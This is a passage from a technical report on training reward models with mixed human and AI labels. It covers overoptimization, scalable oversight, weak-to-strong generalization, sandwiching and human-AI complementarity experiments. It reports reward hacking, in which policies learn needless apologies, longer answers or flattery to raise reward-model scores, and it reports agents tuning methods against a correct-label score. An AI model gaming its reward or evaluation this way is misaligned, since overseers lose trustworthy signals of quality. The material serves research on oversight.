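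The quality of the human labels matters just as much. The "human" policies in *RLTHF* learned from labels that the researchers had altered to agree with a reward model. With the original labels, the human-only win rate on HH-RLHF was 51.0 percent instead of 55.7. Using the lower rate would shrink the gap to 1.8 points and raise the recovery ratio for targeted labeling from 137 to 494 percent, with no change to the targeted policy.

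### What an average can hide

Disagreement among people limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose each test label is one person's vote, and a quarter of the votes go against the majority. A reward model that always sides with the majority will score only 75 percent. One that does so 90 percent of the time will score 70 percent, and one that does so 82 percent of the time will score 66 percent. The test halves the difference between these last two models from 8 points to 4, so a 2-point margin in test scores allows a 4-point difference in how often the models side with the majority.

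Several models with similar scores may still be below this limit. On the Arena votes collected by Frick and colleagues, the best panel of LLM judges in 2024 scored 68.6 percent and the best reward model 66.6 percent, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* later reached 70.6 percent. A team can estimate the limit for its own data from repeat labels, as in the audit described earlier. Taking the majority of three votes would lower the error rate in this example from 25 to about 16 percent.

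Similar averages can also conceal large differences between types of prompt. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data from two starting models:

| Score on *RewardBench 2* | Built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Ties between equally good answers | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
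| Factuality | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Exact instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Average | 73.3 | 72.8 |

The two models' average scores are half a point apart, but the Qwen model scores ten points higher on math and ten points lower on safety. A mixture of human and AI labels could easily produce a similar pattern if people labeled one subject and an AI judge labeled another.

A weak category may matter more than a reward model's average suggests, because a policy can exploit it during training. Frick and colleagues found that reward models' results in their weaker categories had a correlation of 0.80 with the policy's score, compared with 0.77 for their average results. That difference means little with only nine reward models, but the reasoning applies to any policy trained on varied prompts.

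Testing to within 2 points would take thousands of pairs per category. With a 5-point margin, about 650 pairs per category are enough if the two models disagree on 15 percent of them, and people have to label only the 100 or so on which the models disagree. Even if the models are equally good in all of ten categories, a 90 percent chance of passing each one gives only a 35 percent chance of passing them all. A single failure is therefore a reason to collect more labels in that category before rejecting the mixture.

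### Optimizing until the score fails

Some faults have almost no effect on accuracy because the responses that reveal them are rare in the test set. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If needless apologies decide one test pair in a hundred, this fault can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a policy trained with the reward model can learn to apologize in every response.

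As a policy is optimized against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality of the responses rises at first and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study it, introduced by Gao and colleagues. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the training data for smaller reward models. Researchers then optimize a policy against a smaller model and track the gold model's score. Larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

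Reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they fail. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, optimizing harder against such models caused almost no loss of true quality in some cases and a clear decline in others. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

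Best-of-N sampling is the least resource-intensive way to look for such failures. The team uses each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and checks whether the selected responses keep improving as the sets grow. Frick and colleagues ran this test with up to 32 responses and checked correctness automatically. On one set of coding problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of responses grew.

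Best-of-N changes the output less than training can. The KL divergence, the usual measure of distance from the original policy, is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.6 for 4 responses, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64, and each further doubling adds only about 0.7. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, toward responses the original policy would almost never write. Finding a fault that appears only on such responses requires a training run.

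The team should continue that run past the point where it would normally stop, or weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It can then compare the two policies at equal distances from that model. If the policy trained with the mixture begins to decline much earlier, the reward models don't match, even if the policies were equally good at the normal stopping point. People also need to read some responses, because not every fault shows up in a metric. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that too much optimization can make a model verbose, flattering or rigid even without measurable reward hacking.

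### A short protocol

1. Before training, write down how the reward model will be used, which prompts matter and what margin counts as a match.
2. Train reward models on AI labels alone, the mixture and human labels alone. Start them all from the policy's own starting model, give each the same effort in choosing settings, and repeat each at least three times.
3. Set aside about 4,000 random test pairs, with responses from the policy that the team will train. Don't use them to train the judge, set weights or decide when to stop. Have people label them without seeing the AI label, and get two more labels on several hundred.
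4. Report all three accuracies, the gap between AI-only and human-only training with its interval, and the result of the equivalence test. Add results for each important category, with a wider margin if necessary.
5. Compare best-of-N results up to at least 64 responses.
6. Train a policy with each kind of reward model. Have people compare the mixture's policy with the human-label policy at the planned stopping point and again after further training. About 1,100 comparisons are enough to show that the win rate is within 5 points of 50 percent, if the policies are equally good.
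7. State the result with its limits, for example "within 2 points of a reward model trained on 50,000 human labels, on customer-service prompts, with this policy."

A team that can't do all of this should keep the human comparison of policies in step 6 and include a policy trained on AI labels alone. If people can't distinguish that policy from the human-label policy either, the comparison is too insensitive to show a match, or the human labels made no difference on this task.

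## Do mixed labels extend human oversight or only make it cheaper?

Mixing human and AI labels can make human oversight cheaper, but there is little evidence yet that it lets people oversee work they can't judge themselves. Most methods for combining the labels treat the human ones as correct, so they also reproduce people's mistakes. Mixing could still extend oversight if the money saved is spent on better human judgment, or if the models involved can draw on information the labelers lack.

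### Two aims with one name

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for two aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the first with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The user could judge its work well by inspecting the room for a few hours, but not after every training episode, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes combining a few thorough evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. One experiment it suggests is to give an agent its reward on a random 10 percent of episodes and see whether it learns nearly as fast as with all of them. A mixed-label reward model follows the same plan, with human labels as the thorough evaluations and AI labels as the substitute.

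The plan assumes that the thorough evaluation is correct. A robot gains nothing by hiding a mess under the rug if the user will find it during the inspection. But a user who never looks there will reward the robot for hiding the mess, even after a long inspection.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) study how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Some researchers now call this "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says scalable oversight is worth studying both because frequent human evaluation is costly and because complex behavior is hard to judge.

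Extending human oversight and making it cheaper are overlapping aims. Mallen and Belrose, who follow the 2016 definition, give the example of code with a subtle security flaw, which people could label correctly only at enormous expense. For a team that can't afford specialists, labeling this code is a problem of both cost and difficulty. The two aims are completely distinct only when nobody can find the flaw at any price.

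### Errors that labelers share

Suppose each pair contains a sound program and a more polished one with a hidden security fault. Reviewers approve the faulty program over the sound one 60 percent of the time. An AI judge that recognizes the fault picks the faulty program only 10 percent of the time. The team has people label a random sample and applies the bias correction described earlier:

corrected rate = 10% − (10% − 60%) = 60%

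The correction treats the judge's better answers as bias and removes them, so the reward model learns to prefer the faulty program. Tuning the correction doesn't help, because the target is still the rate at which reviewers pick the faulty program. More human labels don't help either, because they only measure that rate more precisely. Majority votes increase the error. If reviewers err independently, a vote of three picks the faulty program 65 percent of the time, and a vote of nine picks it 73 percent of the time.

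An audit would also mislead the team. If the judge and the reviewers err independently, they will agree on only 42 percent of these pairs. A worse judge that misses the fault and picks the polished program 90 percent of the time would agree with the reviewers on 58 percent. A team that weights judges by their agreement with people would trust the worse judge more. If the team had people relabel these pairs, it would replace labels that are 90 percent accurate with labels that are 40 percent accurate.

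*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and that feedback on advanced systems will typically be biased in unknown ways. It also warns that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots, which would give "human" labels some of the same errors as AI labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that mixing two biased sources of data generally can't produce an estimate that approaches the truth as the amount of data grows.

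The argument is strongest where the right answer doesn't depend on what the labelers think. A program has a security fault whether or not anyone notices it. But if the question is which of two tones people prefer, their considered choice is the right answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. Many comparisons involve both kinds of question, since a response can be pleasant to read and factually wrong.

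### How a mixture could reach further

A team that saves money by using AI labels can spend it on better human labels. Suppose it has $10,000 to label 10,000 pairs, enough to pay ordinary annotators $1 per pair. If an AI judge labels 9,500 easy pairs at one cent each, the team has $9,905 left for the other 500, or nearly $20 per pair. At $100 an hour, that buys about 12 minutes of a specialist's time. If the specialist can run both programs in a pair and find the fault nine times out of ten, the team gets correct labels that it couldn't have gotten from any number of ordinary reviews. The team can also spend the money on tools and guidelines, which greatly improved the annotators' labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

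This works only if the judge is reliable on the 9,500 pairs and the team can tell which 500 are hard. A pair with a hidden fault may look easy to everyone, including the judge.

AI labels may also draw on knowledge that human labelers lack. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this on pairs of blog posts, one written by a man and one by a woman. Five annotators identified the man's post correctly 60 percent of the time on the test pairs. A pretrained model that generated its own labels reached about 80 percent, as high as it did with correct labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and rules out contradictions such as A beating B and B beating A.

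In a larger trial, the researchers used the method with a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label comparisons, then trained a reward model on them and a policy against that reward model. On average, this policy scored about as well as one whose reward model was trained on the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The scores came from a Claude 4 Opus reward model, so they can't show errors that this reward model misses.

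Other results better fit the view that mixed labels only make oversight cheaper. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a reward model trained with the same method was right on 71 to 75 percent of moral judgments, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. This suggests that AI labels can replace human ones on this task, but it doesn't show that they improve on people's judgment.

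Without human labels, a model may also apply a different criterion from the one people intend. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the prompt specified factual correctness, but nearly all the methods, including some that had learned from labels on easy examples, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A few human labels may therefore fail to convey the intended criterion if a more obvious feature fits them equally well. They would be more useful on pairs where the intended criterion and that feature favor different answers.

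### Can a model learn more than its labels contain?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the supervisor knows less than the model it trains. Since no AI was broadly superhuman, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples.
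2. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

The experiments compared a small model with a large model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of the performance gap between them closed when the large model was trained on imperfect labels instead. This works like the recovery ratio, with those two models as the lower and upper baselines.

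The large model almost always outperformed its supervisor. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the large model's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. Mallen and Belrose later found that a similar loss helped little with smaller models.

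Reward models benefited much less. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large model usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. When the supervisor was much weaker, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the large model learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. First training the large model on unlabeled text from the task also helped, but most of the gap remained.

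The type of error in the labels strongly affected how much the student improved on its supervisor. In one experiment, the supervisor could see only some of the features that the student could, which made its mistakes easy to copy, and the student hardly improved on it. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did far better than its labels. In an extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so that the student could repeat it. The student recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with around 20 percent in the original tasks.

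Mistakes that people make for a consistent reason, such as a preference for polished code, are probably easier for a student model to copy. Burns and colleagues also suspect that future models will be good at imitating people, which would make human errors easier to learn than those of a small model. In their experiments, though, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations for why students can surpass their supervisors: greater capacity, stronger or different regularization, and stopping training before they have absorbed the errors.

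Later methods have recovered much more of the gap on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student on pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days on the problem, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent.

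The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap each attempt had recovered. Computing that score requires correct labels, which a team overseeing superhuman work would lack. The agents' best method also worked on math and code. Another method recovered 78 percent of the gap by estimating where the supervisor was likely to be wrong and relying more on the student's own preferences there. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

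*Trust Functions* (2026) also reports almost closing the gap, by learning when to trust the supervisor. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the student can perform worse than its supervisor when the test data differ from the training data. A reward model faces this risk whenever a new policy writes responses unlike the labeled ones.

### Testing people against experts

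Sandwiching is a way to test the second aim with today's models. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but does worse than experts, so its ability is sandwiched between the two. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, or to train it to give them, without help from experts, who only score the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, the same method might work when no experts exist.

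Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, following a proposal by Cotra. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and answered multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, which includes specialized exam questions. The other set came from QuALITY and was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
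|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the assistant alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than either alone, and beat the assistant's best result by about 10 points. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and restarted the conversation to check whether it would give the same answer. This is evidence that people can use a model that is often wrong to get sound answers to questions they can't answer well by themselves.

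The experiment was small and departed from the full design. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers excluded one participant from each task who did far better than the others when working without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system would never see. On MMLU, group votes with the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, were still right only 81 percent of the time. Nobody trained a model on the answers, so the experiment does not show what a reward model would learn from them.

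### When people and AI judge together

More recent experiments have combined human judgments with those of stronger AI judges, with mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. Online workers and an AI rater with a search engine both judged whether each sentence was accurate. More careful human raters had supplied the correct answers.

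The AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual workers and 80.6 percent for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent, while the majority vote was right on 71.3 percent. Using the workers' majority vote on those sentences and the AI's labels on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

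Workers then received different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Their accuracy improved significantly only when the help consisted of the AI's search results and selected quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made workers less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent with votes from workers who saw only the search results and quotations.

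The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice. The combination reached 90.3 percent without assistance, and showing workers the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. Some of the workers who saw only the evidence had also taken part before, so practice may explain part of the earlier gain.

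*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. The test used judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets, covering subjects such as deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and factual accuracy. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer to each item.

People were right on 62.5 percent of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent, but often on different ones. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so choosing perfectly between them would have scored 78.0 percent. On held-out items, choosing perfectly between a person and a model also scored higher than choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Gemini, which suggests that people contribute something a second AI judge does not. The researchers chose tasks on which models do poorly, so the possible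 gain is probably smaller on ordinary data.

In practice, they captured almost none of this gain. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even when they used test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone. The models' stated confidence only moderately predicted their errors. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time.

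AI assistance changed which errors raters caught. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. Others worked through a set of smaller questions, most of which Gemini had already answered.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| People alone, where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
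| People with help, where the AI was wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |

People with Sonnet's help did worse than Sonnet alone. This comparison is not entirely fair, because on two of the datasets Sonnet could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting people. The last two rows matter more for a mixed-label reward model, because a human label adds most where the AI label is wrong. Sonnet gets 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. Unassisted people correct about 127 of these, and people with Sonnet's help correct about 71. The raters were not randomly assigned to the conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the decline.

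A team that shows annotators an AI judge's verdict may therefore collect labels that look better on average but contain fewer corrections. If it uses the same labels for an audit, it will also overestimate the judge's accuracy. Showing annotators only the evidence, or asking them to decide before they see the verdict, may preserve more of their independent judgment. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both.

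### An experiment that would separate the two aims

To find out whether mixed labels extend oversight, researchers need a task where experts can establish the right answer but ordinary annotators often can't. Code with planted security faults would work. The training labels must come only from non-experts and an AI judge, and the expert answers must stay out of both training and tuning. Otherwise expert knowledge could enter the mixture unnoticed, as it did when the AI agents received their scores.

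Researchers would then train one reward model on the non-experts' labels, one on the AI labels, one on the mixture and, for comparison, one on expert labels. The test needs one set of pairs on which non-experts are usually right, to show whether the mixture matches human judgment at lower cost, and another on which non-experts are reliably wrong.

To find pairs that people reliably get wrong, researchers might have ten people label each candidate pair and keep those that at least eight get wrong. About 5 percent of the pairs on which people merely guess would pass by chance, so a new group should label the selected pairs again. The people who label the training data should not take part in either round.

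| Result on pairs that non-experts get wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The mixture is mostly wrong, and gets worse as the human share rises | The labelers' errors limit the mixture |
| The mixture is mostly right, but no better than AI labels alone | The AI judge supplies the knowledge, and the human labels add nothing here |
| The mixture is better than either source alone | Combining the labels extends what either could oversee |

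The comparison needs to include the AI-only reward model. In the code example, people choose the faulty program 60 percent of the time and the AI judge chooses it 10 percent of the time. An equal mixture of their labels, without correction, favors it 35 percent of the time, so the reward model ranks the sound program first. The AI labels alone would have given the same ranking with more confidence, but without that comparison the mixture would look like an improvement on human oversight.

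The second set should also include pairs that the AI judge gets wrong. If the reward model ranks those correctly too, it must have learned something that neither set of labels contained directly, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments sometimes did. The planted faults should be new, because the pretraining data may contain the answers to familiar ones. None of the experiments described above meets all these conditions. Burns and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the student's training labels, but they used a small model in place of people. Bowman and colleagues used people but did not train a model on their answers.
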